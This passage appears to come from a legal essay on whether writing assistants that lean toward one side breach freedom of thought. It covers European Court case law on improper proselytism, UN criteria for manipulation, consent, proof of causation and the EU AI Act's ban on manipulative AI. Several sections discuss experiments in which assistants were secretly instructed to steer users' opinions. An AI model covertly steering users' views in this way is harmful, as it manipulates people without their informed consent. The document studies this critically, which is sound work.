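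This would let courts protect a trivial thought from a brain implant without protecting it from a billboard. But it could also reintroduce exceptions indirectly. A judge who approves of an influence's aim, such as getting more people vaccinated, may be tempted to find that the interference was not serious. To keep the right absolute, the judge would have to assess how the influence worked and what it did to the person, without considering its purpose.

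### A passing view on standardised testing

Suppose a woman has never thought much about standardised testing in schools. When asked whether it is good, she picks 3 on a scale from 1 to 5. After writing a short essay with an assistant that favours testing, she picks 4. The table shows how each reading of the right would apply to her original view.

| Reading | Is her view protected? | What she would still have to show |
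|---|---|---|
| Any thought, as in General comment No. 22 | Yes | That the influence was of a forbidden kind |
| Any thought, but only against serious interference (Bublitz) | Yes | That the interference was serious, which may be harder if the view matters little to her |
| Serious and coherent views only (Ligthart) | Doubtful | That her view was serious and coherent enough, and that the influence was of a forbidden kind |
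| The right to hold opinions, Article 19(1) | Yes | That the influence was an "interference" |

On Ligthart's reading, it is doubtful that the right protects a view on education policy that someone formed in a few seconds and has never connected to their other beliefs. The European Court's test covers both the importance of a view and the way a person holds it. Education policy is a political subject, and Ligthart expects political ideas to qualify, but a view held this way is not very cogent or coherent. The view of a teacher who has campaigned against testing for twenty years would meet that part of the test.

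The experiments by Ashkinaze and colleagues, in which people wrote about imagined futures, suggest but do not prove that an assistant has the most influence on people without settled opinions. If so, the narrow reading would give the strongest protection to people with settled opinions, who need it least. It would also protect convictions better than the thinking that leads to them.

A defender of the narrow reading can reply that other rights protect the opinions it leaves out. This is a good answer under the Covenant, because Article 19(1) protects a user's opinion without exception even if Article 18 does not cover it. The answer is weaker under the European Convention, because a user whose view is too slight for Article 9 would have to rely on Article 10, which on its face lets a state justify the interference.

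## Telling manipulation from permitted influence

Teachers, advertisers and friends change people's minds every day, often on purpose. A right against every influence on thought would forbid history lessons and election posters. It would also defeat its own purpose because, as Ligthart and colleagues point out, people need other people's ideas and objections to think freely. The right therefore needs a threshold that separates interference from permitted influence. A court has to decide at the outset whether an influence crosses it, because no aim can excuse an interference with an absolute right.

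The threshold of seriousness that Ligthart now favours concerns how strong an influence must be. Courts would also need to know which kinds of influence are forbidden, but international law has no agreed answer. There are at least five candidate tests, which differ on whether the influence must be intentional, hidden, successful or harmful.

### Coercion

Coercion is the only one of the five named in the text of the right, in Article 18(2) of the Covenant. International human rights law has no single definition of it. According to Shaheed, national laws generally require force or a threat, express or implied, that puts the victim in immediate and reasonable fear and makes her act against her will. The drafting history suggests that coercion also includes some "psychological" influence, but not persuasion.

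One test for impermissible influence is whether it relies on a threat, because a person under threat responds to the threat rather than to the merits of a view. But a threat works only if the person knows about it, so this test misses influence that people do not notice.

Coercion may also be a poor way to change beliefs. In a separate opinion in *Kokkinakis v. Greece*, a case discussed below, Judge Martens argued that coercion can only make people join a religious group or stay in one, and does not change the beliefs of true believers. He may overstate this, since years of isolation could wear down a conviction. But if he is mostly right, a test limited to coercion would protect inner thought mainly against the methods least likely to change it.

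### Improper pressure

The European Court of Human Rights developed a broader test in two cases about missionaries in Greece. A 1938 Greek law made it a crime to try to undermine someone's religious beliefs through inducements or fraud, or by exploiting the person's "inexperience, trust, need, low intellect or naïvety".

In *Kokkinakis v. Greece* (1993), Kokkinakis, a Jehovah's Witness, and his wife called on Mrs Kyriakaki, who let them in and listened until the police arrived. Her husband, a cantor in the Orthodox Church, had called the police. The Greek courts convicted Kokkinakis, but the European Court held by six votes to three that the conviction violated his freedom of religion. The Court reasoned that this freedom includes the right to try to convince one's neighbour, because without that right the freedom to change one's religion would probably remain "a dead letter".

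The Court did not protect "improper proselytism", but it declined to give a general definition of the term. It took its examples from a 1956 report prepared under the World Council of Churches: offering material or social advantages, putting improper pressure on people in distress or need, and using violence or brainwashing. Greece lost because its courts had repeated the words of the statute without explaining what made Kokkinakis's conduct improper.

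*Larissis and Others v. Greece* (1998) shows how the test applies to people of unequal power. Three Pentecostal air force officers had tried to convert three lower-ranking airmen and several civilians. According to the Greek military court, one officer tried more than fifty times with the same airman. There was no evidence that the officers had used threats or rewards. The European Court still accepted that Greece could punish them for approaching the airmen, because a subordinate finds it hard to rebuff a superior or walk away from a conversation the superior has started. Two of the airmen had felt pressure because of the officers' rank, "even if this pressure was not consciously applied".

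The third airman, Kafkas, testified that nobody had pressured him and that he had started the discussions himself. The Court deferred to the Greek judges, who had heard him in person, and concluded that he too must have felt constrained to some extent. Two of the nine judges disagreed with the outcome on this point. The ruling allows a court to infer pressure from the relationship. This could help people who do not notice that someone is influencing them, but it also allows a court to override a person's account of why she changed her mind.

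The Court reached the opposite result for the civilians, finding no improper pressure and holding that punishing the officers for approaching them violated the officers' rights. One of the civilians, Mrs Zounara, was distressed because her marriage was breaking down, but she had sought the officers out and was later able to cut all ties with their church, so her distress alone was not enough to make the pressure improper.

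The majority in *Kokkinakis* did not treat an intention to convert as improper in itself. Judge Valticos, who dissented in part, considered any deliberate attempt to change someone's religious opinions improper if it went beyond an exchange of views, whether it worked "by flooding or drop by drop". His standard would have outlawed most missionary work. *The Autonomous Mind* (McCarthy-Jones, 2019) includes "unreasonable propaganda" among the means that the Court has suggested are improper, but the phrase comes from Valticos's dissent.

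In both cases, a state had punished the persuader. The Court decided that Greece was allowed to protect the airmen, but did not decide that it had to, and no airman complained that his own freedom of thought had been violated. The decisions are good authority that unequal power can make persuasion improper, but they give weaker support for the idea that the person persuaded has a claim.

### The four UN factors

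Shaheed's report to the UN General Assembly contains the most detailed list of criteria for manipulation. Shaheed suggests that anyone assessing a practice could consider four factors, among others:

- **Consent:** whether the person agreed to the practice, openly or tacitly, and whether this consent was free and informed.
- **Concealment:** whether a "reasonable person" would be aware of the intended influence, for example because an advertisement carries a label.
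- **Unequal power:** whether the influencer is more powerful and uses that power to promote one narrative to the exclusion of others. It also matters whether this is limited, transparent and consistent, and whether the recipient can easily change or appeal it.
- **Harm:** whether the influence is harmful in intent or effect. Some of the commentators he cites require harm, while others consider it only an aggravating factor.

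The importance of each factor depends on the setting. Parents have far more power than their children and rarely ask for consent, so Shaheed suggests that influence within a family might be impermissible only if it causes harm. For software that filters what children see, unequal power might matter more. He also notes that the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child has urged states to identify, define and prohibit digital practices that manipulate children's thought.

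The concealment factor is practical because it depends on what a reasonable person would notice, so a court would not have to establish what a particular user noticed. The list's main weakness is that it has no rule for combining the factors. Suppose a health ministry secretly pays popular video makers to praise a vaccine. It has concealed its role, and viewers have not consented to a government campaign. The ministry is powerful, but viewers can still find other opinions, and the vaccine will probably benefit them. Shaheed writes that influence which undermines rational decision-making may impair freedom of thought even if its aim is widely considered good, so the benefit would not settle the matter. Two judges could conscientiously apply all four factors to this case and still disagree.

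An older test, from the legal scholar Manfred Nowak, also relies on consent. As McCarthy-Jones reports, Nowak considers influence impermissible when it uses coercion, threats or "some other prohibited means" against a person's will or without at least her implicit approval. The test is partly circular, because it is supposed to tell us which other means the law prohibits.

### Bypassing rational control

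Christoph Bublitz starts with rational argument, the clearest case of legitimate influence. In a free exchange of ideas, the better argument wins by what the philosopher Jürgen Habermas called "unforced force". In McCarthy-Jones's summary of this approach, illegitimate influence disables or bypasses a person's ability to assess information rationally.

It is harder to tell when an influence circumvents someone's reasoning than when a drug disables it. Psychologists distinguish fast, intuitive thinking, which relies on rules of thumb, from slow, deliberate reasoning. Many advertisements appeal to fast thinking. According to McCarthy-Jones, such advertisements arguably do not diminish viewers' capacity to reason, because viewers can still stop and think.

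Other philosophers disagree about how far the idea extends. Thomas Douglas defends a right against some influences that work through processes that don't respond to reasons, most obviously brain interventions without consent. *The Right to Mental Autonomy* contains a stricter version, a right to form attitudes in light of reasons, which also protects people against advertising and nudges that give them no reasons.

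The strict version would cover many influences that people value, such as a hymn or a teacher's enthusiasm. It would also be hard to apply to something like a photograph of a famine, which provokes an immediate emotional response but also gives the viewer a reason to donate. A court could avoid these problems by counting only direct changes to the brain, which bypass psychological processes, but then no written text could violate the right, because a reader has to process it first. Ligthart and colleagues say it is disputed how much the distinction between direct changes and psychological influence matters, and they consider it plausible that manipulation and undue influence can also infringe the right.

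A one-sided selection of true arguments is hard to classify under any version of this test. It gives a person reasons and lets her assess each one, but she cannot weigh arguments she never sees. A barrister can present just one side in court because everyone knows her role and an opponent will reply. The same selection could be more troubling if nobody replied and the audience did not know that someone had chosen the arguments.

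### Hidden influence and the 2019 declaration

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, who study the ethics of technology, define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in a person's decision-making. This definition fits the undisclosed selection better, at least if the selection exploits a weakness such as a tendency to trust whatever comes to mind first. The focus on concealment has some support in psychology. According to McCarthy-Jones, people naturally resist when they know someone is trying to persuade them, so marketers try to make the attempt less noticeable.

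The definition leaves open what has to be hidden. *Freedom of thought is threatened by states, big tech and even ourselves* (McCarthy-Jones, 2024) describes a shopping website that falsely tells a visitor that "Abby in London" has just bought a pillow. The visitor knows the shop wants to sell her a pillow, but not that the message is false or that it is meant to make her fear missing out. A court that asked only whether the shop hid its aim of making a sale would miss the manipulation.

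Exploitation can also happen in the open. Smokers know that nicotine makes cigarettes addictive, but knowing this does not remove the craving. McCarthy-Jones makes the same point about the techniques that social networks use to keep people's attention. A test that requires concealment would exclude such cases.

The Council of Europe's *Declaration on the manipulative capabilities of algorithmic processes* contains a broader version of the idea. The Committee of Ministers, which represents the member states' governments, adopted it on 13 February 2019. The ministers warned that machine learning can influence emotions and thoughts, "sometimes subliminally", and that finely personalised persuasion may affect people's ability to form opinions independently. They wrote that unacceptable manipulation may be subliminal, may exploit vulnerabilities or cognitive biases, "and/or" may encroach on the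 independence and authenticity of a person's decisions, so any one of these features could be enough. This wording would cover open exploitation of people's weaknesses, but perhaps also a great deal of ordinary advertising.

The declaration is not binding. In it, the ministers "draw attention" to a threat and "encourage" governments to respond, including through effective legal guarantees. A government that did nothing would not violate a treaty, and a user could not sue a company for breaching the declaration. The European Union's later ban on certain manipulative AI systems, by contrast, is binding. Non-binding texts can still influence how officials and judges interpret binding ones. For example, the Venice Commission's *Joint Report on Digital Technologies and Elections* quotes the declaration on the need to reassess the rules for political campaigns. The Commission advises the Council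 of Europe on constitutional law, so the quotation gives the ministers' concern more weight.

Even as guidance, the declaration provides little help in deciding a particular case. The ministers asked member states to hold public debates on where to draw the line between persuasion and manipulation, and did not claim to have drawn it themselves. They also called the effects of algorithmic persuasion "underexplored" and concentrated on the use of data to profile and target people. The declaration does show that European governments took the problem seriously in 2019, four years before the first experiment with opinionated autocomplete.

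### Comparing the tests

| Test | Intention | Concealment | Effect | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coercion (Article 18(2)) | Not always; the effect of a policy can be enough | No; the victim usually knows of the threat | No change of mind needed, as Kang's case against South Korea shows | Usually force, a penalty or the loss of something important |
| Improper pressure (*Kokkinakis* and *Larissis*) | The pressure need not be conscious | No | The airmen felt constrained; conversion was not necessary | No separate harm |
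| Four factors (Shaheed) | Not a separate factor | One factor among several | Not settled; the factors concern practices that alter thought | Disputed |
| Bypassing rational control (Bublitz) | Not part of the test | No | Yes; the influence must disable or circumvent reasoning | No separate harm |
| Hidden exploitation (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum) | Suggested by the word "exploit" | Yes | The influence must act on a weakness in decision-making | No separate harm |

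Whether manipulation requires intention matters most when influence arises by accident. The officers in *Larissis* meant to convert the airmen but may not have meant to pressure them, and the Court still considered the pressure improper. The Court has not decided a case in which nobody intended to influence the person. Under Bublitz's test, the lack of intention would not necessarily matter, because the test concerns what happens to a person's reasoning. Exploitation is harder to argue when the influencer did not know about the person's weakness.

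Bublitz's test requires evidence of whether the influence bypassed people's reasoning or gave them good reasons to change their minds. A survey can show that their opinions changed, but not which of these caused the change. Improper pressure may be easier to prove, since a court can infer it from the relationship between the people involved.

### Choices that someone has to arrange

Some influence is unavoidable because people have to see options in some form before choosing between them. On a ballot paper, one candidate has to come first. McCarthy-Jones points out that this candidate gains a small but measurable advantage, even if the order is alphabetical and nobody meant to favour anyone. Defenders of nudging add that people remain free to choose another option.

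A printed ballot has to list the candidates in some order, and that order can influence votes. If unavoidable influence like this violated an absolute right, every election with printed ballots would violate it. This is a strong reason to treat some influences as outside the right. But the need for an order doesn't justify choosing one that favours a particular candidate, as a government would if it put its own candidate first on every ballot.

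Some US states rotate the order of candidates' names on the ballot across districts. Suppose being listed first gives a candidate 1,000 extra votes among 100,000 voters (an invented figure). If two candidates are each listed first for half the voters, each gains about 500 votes and neither has an overall advantage, but the order still influences individual voters as much as it would without rotation.

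McCarthy-Jones writes that listing candidates alphabetically on ballots arguably violates voters' right to freedom of thought. This is hard to accept, because rotating the order of names across ballots fixes the unfairness between candidates without reducing the influence on any voter's mind. The problem with alphabetical ballots seems to be unfairness to candidates more than interference with thought.

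### The free-speech objection

The main objection to an absolute right against manipulation is that people could use it to silence others. McCarthy-Jones, who supports a stronger right to freedom of thought, warns that activists could claim that their opponents' speech manipulates people. If a court accepted that claim and treated the right as absolute, it might give no weight to the speaker's own rights.

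Greece's highest criminal court has already used the listener's freedom as a reason to punish the speaker. In July 1993, two months after *Kokkinakis*, it dismissed the air force officers' appeal. According to the judgment in *Larissis*, the Greek court said that the law did not punish anyone's beliefs, only attempts to intrude on other people's beliefs in order to change them, which it called "quite incompatible with religious freedom".

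The burden of such a law can fall mostly on minorities. According to figures that Kokkinakis submitted and the Greek government did not challenge, the authorities arrested 4,400 Jehovah's Witnesses between 1975 and 1992, and courts convicted 208 of them, fewer than one in twenty. The figures do not show how many arrests were for proselytism, and the government pointed to a decline in convictions. They still illustrate how a state can discourage speech through arrests, even when few lead to convictions.

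One reply is that courts can judge methods instead of messages and require specific evidence. The European Court largely did this in *Kokkinakis* when it refused to accept a conviction whose reasoning merely repeated the statute. Judge Martens thought this safeguard was too weak. He argued that a state must be neutral in religious matters and so has no standard for deciding which persuasion is proper. Judge Pettiti considered the Greek law itself a violation, and he objected to letting the state assess a person's weakness in order to punish someone who had tried to convert her. But he still accepted limits on coercion and "manipulative techniques".

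Governments could also respond to manipulation without restricting speech. McCarthy-Jones suggests teaching people how persuasion works and requiring advertisements to disclose the psychological techniques they use. These measures carry less risk of censorship, but they leave people to protect themselves, and he concedes that they may not work. The experiments with opinionated assistants support that doubt, because warnings failed to protect people who wrote with biased autocomplete.

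Another response would be to make freedom of thought an ordinary right that courts could balance against speech. Bublitz opposes this. In a lecture reported by the Nathanson Centre, he argued that the drafters agreed the right should be absolute but did not settle every detail of its scope, so interpreters should preserve that agreement and work out the details. Hengameh Saberi, who commented on the lecture, largely agreed with his reading of the history but questioned whether calling a right absolute guarantees protection. Courts often face several fundamental principles at once, and calling one absolute may not decide which prevails.

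The best reply may be to distinguish what a state does itself from what it must prevent others from doing. Ligthart and colleagues describe only the negative side of the right, the duty not to interfere, as absolute. Under that duty, a state could never justify manipulating its citizens. But when it restricts one private person's speech to protect another's thought, it also limits freedom of expression, so it must show that the restriction is necessary and proportionate. The European Court required Greece to meet the same test when Greece punished people for manifesting their religion. This distinction gives dissenters considerable protection against misuse of the right, but it also means that someone manipulated by a private company may not be able to rely on the right's absolute protection.

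## Whether a leaning writing assistant breaches the right

Human rights treaties bind states, but private companies provide most writing assistants. A user whose assistant pushes her toward one side of an issue cannot sue its provider under the Covenant or the European Convention. She can bring a complaint only against a state, either for steering her itself or for failing to protect her from someone else who did.

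### Whom the treaties bind

Shaheed explains that states have three kinds of duty under human rights treaties. They must respect a right by not violating it themselves, protect it against others, and fulfil it by creating the conditions in which people can exercise it. Article 2 of the Covenant requires states "to respect and to ensure" its rights. In General comment No. 34, the UN Human Rights Committee says that states must also protect freedom of opinion from interference by private companies, as far as the right can apply between private parties. This does not make a state liable for everything a company does. A government that passed and enforced a sensible law could meet its duty even if one provider evaded the law.

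Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, companies have a separate responsibility to avoid violating people's rights and to address any harm they are involved in. The principles are not legally binding. Shaheed asks technology companies to consider how their products might violate freedom of thought, "including in the hands of third parties", and to adopt alternatives that comply better. A provider should therefore consider what happens when another business builds a product on its model and instructs the model to favour one side.

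National law can go further, and the Colombian judgment on cognitive processes might bind a provider directly.

### One assistant in five situations

Suppose a woman with no firm view on standardised testing writes to her school board about it, and her writing assistant's suggestions favour testing. Whether this violates her freedom of thought depends partly on where the lean came from and whether she could avoid it.

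Perhaps nobody intended the lean, and the model picked it up in training. An unintended lean may have no effect on her inner thought. The experiments that found changes in attitudes used assistants instructed to take a side, while research on unintended leans has mostly measured text. Most tests for forbidden influence would not cover such a lean, because nobody is threatening her or deliberately exploiting a weakness. Alegre (2022), in *Toward an International Agenda to Protect the Forum Internum*, argues that the problem is not necessarily a technology itself but the purpose for which people design or use it. On that view, an accident is not a violation, although under Bublitz's test a lean without a purpose could still be one. The Guiding Principles make the provider responsible for looking for leans, and the state may have to act on a known risk. If an audit reveals the lean and the provider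 chooses to leave it in place, the provider can no longer call it just an accident.

If the provider secretly told the assistant to favour testing, the evidence of an effect on inner thought is much better, because the main experiments used hidden instructions of this kind. The influence also looks more like manipulation, because the woman has not agreed to it, a reasonable person would probably not notice it, and the provider controls which arguments she sees. Still, she can read each suggestion and reject it. The provider is responsible, as is any company that adds such an instruction to someone else's model, but the treaties bind neither, so her claim would be that the state failed to protect her.

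Alegre and Shull (2024), in *Freedom of Thought: Reviving and Protecting a Forgotten Human Right*, call for a legal test of manipulation by technology. ODIHR's *Think Again* (2025), a policy brief from the human rights office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, lists their eight factors. Secret steering through a popular assistant would meet at least four of them: it reaches many people, they do not know about it, they do not understand its effect, and the provider is more powerful than they are. If people wrote with the assistant every day, the intensity and length of exposure would count too. The case is weaker or unproven on the other three factors: whether the design bypasses rational faculties, whether it targets particular biases or vulnerabilities, and whether people can in practice say no. Unlike some political advertising, the experimental assistants did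 not tailor their position to each user's personality.

A lean that the woman chose or was told about is less likely to be a forbidden kind of influence than secret steering, because it is open. If she asks the assistant to argue for testing, she is using it much as she would use a speechwriter. Writing for one side may still change her view, but she decided to do it. If the provider only tells her about the lean, she has chosen less, though she can use something else. In either case, her inner thought may change as much as it would under secret steering, since the warnings in the 2026 experiment did not reliably reduce the shift. The provider is responsible for describing the lean accurately, and the user is responsible for what she does with that information.

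The education ministry might instead run the assistant, or order providers to make their assistants favour testing. The effect on the woman's thought might be no greater, but the state would be directly responsible. If this kind of influence was forbidden, the ministry could not use the benefits of testing to justify it. Governments openly campaign for their policies, so a clearly labelled ministry assistant that people could easily avoid might be no worse than a leaflet. A secret order to every provider would be much worse, because switching assistants would not help her. Irene Khan, the UN's outgoing expert on freedom of expression, warned in 2026 that state authority and the power of dominant technology companies are converging, which she sees as a threat to people's ability to form independent opinions, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Special Rapporteur Warns of ‘Crisis of Expression’*.

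A school or employer might also make the assistant compulsory. Daily use could expose people to its lean for far longer than the experiments did, although nobody has measured the effect on their thinking. Improper pressure is most plausible when use is compulsory. In *Larissis*, the European Court accepted that the officers' rank put pressure on the airmen, and ODIHR mentions that differences in power may matter in the workplace. The comparison is imperfect because the officers were trying to convert the airmen, while a teacher who requires an assistant may not know that it leans.

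The kind of writing also matters. A press officer who drafts a statement in favour of testing is expressing her employer's position, but a student who writes an essay on testing may be working out her own. The student would have a weaker complaint if she could use another tool without losing marks. Shaheed's concerns about religious or ideological instruction are about compulsory teaching, which at least 32 states reportedly require in all or most state-funded schools without a secular alternative.

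The state is directly responsible for what a state school does, because the school acts for it, but an employee of a private company would again have to rely on the state's duty to protect her. Children may have stronger protection. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, in a comment that Alegre quotes, says that states should ensure that nobody uses automated systems "to affect or influence children's behaviour or emotions". Read literally, this would forbid much educational software, so the Committee presumably meant something narrower.

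The table predicts how four of the tests would apply.

| Situation | Coercion | Improper pressure | Shaheed's four factors | Hidden exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody intended the lean | No | No | Unclear | Probably not |
| The provider steers secretly | No | Unlikely | Probably | Yes, if it exploits a weakness |
| The user knows of the lean or chose it | No | No | Probably not, if she can refuse | No |
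| The government steers secretly | Only with a threat or penalty | Possible | Probably | Yes, if it exploits a weakness |
| A school or employer requires the tool | Possible, if refusal costs a job or a grade | Plausible | Depends on concealment and the chance to opt out | Only if the lean is hidden |

All four tests would normally allow a lean that the user freely chose. They differ most on secret steering. A test limited to coercion would permit secret steering even by a government, as long as nobody faced a penalty. Under that test, the woman would do better to rely on the broader wording of Article 19(1) of the Covenant.

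The table omits Bublitz's test because its result depends on how suggestions change people's minds, regardless of who arranged them. If the suggestions mainly supply new arguments, the user is still forming her opinion by reasoning. The case for a violation is stronger if the suggestions make some arguments easier to recall than others, or lead her to infer an opinion from sentences she did not write. The experiments have not established which of these happens.

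### Arguments for and against a breach

Most users do not notice the lean, which is good evidence that the influence is hidden. A provider can answer that users remain free to edit the text, reject suggestions or switch the assistant off. Editing protects what a person publishes better than what she thinks, because she has to read a suggestion before rejecting it. ODIHR also cites studies showing that people generally trust machines more than other people and so accept machine output more easily. Switching the assistant off ends the exposure, but a user who has not noticed the lean has little reason to do so.

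An influence is not unlawful merely because people are unaware of it. People rarely notice how the order of news stories affects them, and a friend may change their minds by raising one subject instead of another.

The timing of the influence supports the case for a breach, because a suggestion enters the writer's own sentence while she is deciding what she thinks. An article reaches her as someone else's finished work. David Kaye, a former UN expert on freedom of expression, has argued that artistic work in progress counts as protected opinion until the artist shares it. The same reasoning could cover a half-written letter, but it would not make every influence on the letter unlawful, because teachers and co-authors also comment on unfinished drafts. Autocomplete moved attitudes more than a list of arguments did, but the experiments did not compare it with a well-written article. A more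 effective influence is also not necessarily less legitimate, since that would make good teaching suspect.

People who argue that there is no breach can point out that the average shift was modest and that most users answered as they would have anyway. But a modest average is compatible with large changes in a few people. If the result of the 2023 experiment held for a million users, about 100,000 more of them would take the assistant's side. That number is a strong reason for a government to pay attention, but it does not make the interference with any one person more serious. Shaheed cites experiments in which search rankings shifted the voting preferences of undecided people by 20% or more, so a rule that treated every effect of this size as a violation would probably cover search engines too.

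Scale matters more to the state's duty to protect. In a June 2026 report, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights recommended that states look for harms from AI that affect groups or accumulate over time, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*. A small lean in millions of conversations could be such a harm, even if no single user could show a serious interference.

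If warnings do not help, users may be unable to defend themselves, which would make the influence look more like manipulation than persuasion. But users may also know that an assistant is biased and still reasonably accept a true argument from it, so the failure of a warning does not show that the assistant bypassed their reasoning.

Nobody has shown that the shift from autocomplete lasts. A change in someone's thoughts need not be permanent to violate the right. Secretly giving her a drug that altered her thoughts for an hour could do so. But duration affects how serious an interference is. Drawing on work by Ligthart and van de Pol, ODIHR also considers how much control a person has over her thoughts afterwards. Someone who has used a leaning assistant once can still read the other side and reconsider, so it is hard to call a single session a serious interference. Years of compulsory use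 would be harder to dismiss, but the experiments do not measure their effect.

Secretly steering users' opinions is most likely to violate the right when a government does it, and could plausibly do so when a company does. The present evidence is too weak to treat every accidental lean as a breach.

### Consent and disclosure

For Shaheed, consent counts only if it is free and informed, which weakens any argument a provider might make that users agreed to the influence by accepting its terms of service. A user who lets software suggest text has not agreed to let it argue for standardised testing, and nobody can give informed consent to an instruction that the provider has hidden. A clause saying that "suggestions may reflect various perspectives" would not help much, because users would still not know which side the assistant favours.

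Consent must also be free. In a 2023 case about Meta's use of personal data, ODIHR reports, the EU's Court of Justice held that users can validly consent to data processing by a dominant social network, but that its dominance is an important factor in whether they consented freely, which the company must prove. The case was not about freedom of thought, but if a court took the same approach to writing assistants, a dominant provider could still rely on consent if it showed that users had a real choice. An employer who required staff to use the assistant would find that difficult to show.

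Consent can determine whether an interference with freedom of thought occurred at all. It matters for that reason even though the right is absolute, like the right not to be tortured, and consent cannot make a violation lawful. Shaheed says that directly altering a person's brain may violate freedom of thought when done without free and informed consent, which leaves room for voluntary medical treatment. A person who asks an assistant to challenge her opinions could likewise be exercising her freedom of thought. She would have to agree beforehand to what the assistant actually does, so telling her about the lean afterwards would not be enough.

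A disclosure that does not reduce the effect is harder to judge. If the influence is wrong because it is hidden, a clear label solves the problem even if the user's opinion shifts just as much. But if it is wrong because it bypasses her reasoning, the label changes nothing unless she decides not to use the assistant. Alegre and Shull's factors distinguish knowing about a tactic from understanding its impact. A user could learn from a label that the assistant favours testing without realising that it might change her own mind. Most participants in the 2026 experiments rejected the idea that the assistant had influenced them.

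Honest disclosure should usually be enough for an adult with a real alternative, because it lets her decide whether to accept the risk. It should count for little when a school or employer has already made that decision for her.

### What a claimant would have to prove

The experiments show what assistants do to groups on average. A claimant would need to connect that result to her own mind. In the 2023 experiment, 35% of the control group and 45% of people with the favourable assistant called social media good for society. Suppose that a claimant used this assistant and answered "good". If the assistant pushed nobody away from that answer, the probability that it caused hers is:

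probability of causation = (share with assistant − share without) / share with assistant

This is (45 − 35) / 45, or about 22%. Many civil courts require a claimant to show that her version is more likely than not, a probability above 50%. For a claimant to meet that standard, the assistant would have had to raise the share of "good" answers from 35% to more than 70%. The European Court nominally requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, although it accepts strong inferences from the facts.

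Personal evidence could improve the claimant's chances. If she had answered the same survey a week earlier, she could show that her opinion had changed, but an article or a conversation with a friend in between could have changed it. Few people have such a record, and the 2023 experiment suggests that the assistant can distort their memory of their earlier opinions. The provider's logs could show which suggestions she saw, but not how they affected her. When Ashkinaze and colleagues had people write about imagined futures with autocomplete, the amount of AI text a person accepted had no relation to their later attitude.

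A claimant may not need to prove that her opinion changed. Alegre argues that an attempt to manipulate someone's mind can violate the right even if it fails, and the decision on Kang, who refused to convert in a South Korean prison, supports this for coercion. If a government secretly instructed an assistant to steer its citizens, she could try to rely on that instruction and her exposure to the assistant, as long as the influence was of a forbidden kind. This argument does not work for an unintended lean, because nobody attempted to manipulate her. She would then have to prove that her opinion changed, which is harder, and she would also have the weakest case that the influence was forbidden.

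Even a deliberate instruction may be hard to prove when the provider controls the evidence. ODIHR notes that companies often invoke intellectual property to avoid disclosing how a system produced a result. According to a summary by the University of Padova Human Rights Centre, the High Commissioner's 2026 report recommends removing excessive trade secrecy claims that impede access to justice. Researchers can measure a lean from outside, but this does not show who caused it or whether anyone intended it.

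European case law on secret surveillance offers a partial solution. In *Klass and Others v. Germany* (1978), the European Court let several lawyers challenge a surveillance law although they could not prove that the authorities had monitored them. Users might make a similar argument against a law that allowed the state to steer writing assistants secretly. The argument would help them less against a company acting alone, because they would also have to show that the state had failed to take reasonable steps against a risk it knew or should have known about. Group averages can help establish that risk by showing that an assistant is likely to affect some people, even if nobody can tell which ones.

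### Rulings and complaints so far

A limited search found no ruling or complaint on whether a writing assistant violates freedom of thought. Alegre (2020), in *Protecting Freedom of Thought in the Digital Age*, reports that many scholars and commentators say there are few cases on the right because nobody could get inside another person's mind.

The closest ruling comes from Spain, where in 2019 the Constitutional Court struck down a legal provision that let political parties collect data on people's political opinions. According to Shaheed, the court found that political microtargeting, the use of personal data to tailor messages to small groups, threatened "ideological freedom", a constitutional principle that covers thought and opinion. Alegre and Shull describe the ruling more cautiously, as recognising that the right was relevant to the case. The national ombudsman had challenged the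 law itself, so no voter had to prove that a targeted message had changed her mind. A similar challenge could avoid the problem of individual proof if a state passed a law on steering writing assistants, but it would be less useful if a company steered them without such a law.

The closest complaint concerned mental health websites that shared data for targeted advertising. Privacy International, a campaign group, filed it with the French data protection authority in 2020, and Alegre supported it with a legal opinion on freedom of thought, according to the Digital Freedom Fund. Like the Spanish case, it was about the use of personal data, but a writing assistant can favour one side without knowing anything about its user. A court therefore could not decide a case about one simply by extending the rules on data.

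## Laws on manipulative AI and platform risk

Laws against AI that steers opinions can apply even if no one proves a violation of freedom of thought. The most direct rule is Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act, which bans certain manipulative AI systems and, unlike the human rights treaties, binds companies. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to a regulator, which can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

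The European Commission, the EU's executive body, explained how it reads the ban in its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The Commission counts freedom of thought among the rights that Article 5 aims to uphold. It also wants regulators to interpret the bans narrowly, because violations carry the Act's highest fines. The guidelines are not binding, and the Court of Justice of the EU has the last word on what the Act means.

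### Techniques that the AI Act bans

A system breaches Article 5(1)(a) only if four conditions hold together:

1. Someone places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness", or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so cause them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
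4. This causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Any writing assistant on sale in the EU meets the first condition. The second is harder to meet because inline suggestions do not look subliminal. The writer sees and reads them, while most of the European Commission's examples are images or sounds too brief or faint to notice. A closer example is "misdirection", in which a system draws attention to some content so that people fail to notice other content. Writers interviewed about reactive writing described something similar when suggestions pulled their attention away from the points they had planned to make. Still, a court may hesitate to call a suggestion subliminal if the user read it and pressed the tab key to accept it.

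A secret instruction to favour one side fits the second type, purposefully manipulative techniques, much better. The Commission describes these as techniques that are designed, or objectively aim, to influence people in ways that undermine their autonomy, often by exploiting cognitive biases. The ban can apply even if people know about the attempt but cannot resist it, which matters because warnings did not reliably reduce the shift in opinions in the 2026 autocomplete experiment.

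A technique can be "purposefully" manipulative even if no human intended the manipulation. The Commission gives the example of a system that learns manipulative techniques from its training data. But it excludes manipulation that is "merely incidental", as long as the provider has taken appropriate precautions where significant harm is likely. An accidental lean will usually be incidental in this sense, since a model can favour one side's arguments without learning any method of making people accept them.

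Deceptive techniques involve false or misleading information. A one-sided selection of true arguments could qualify, because the Commission draws on EU consumer law, under which even accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts a decision. The clearest case would be an assistant that its provider advertises as neutral but secretly instructs to take a side.

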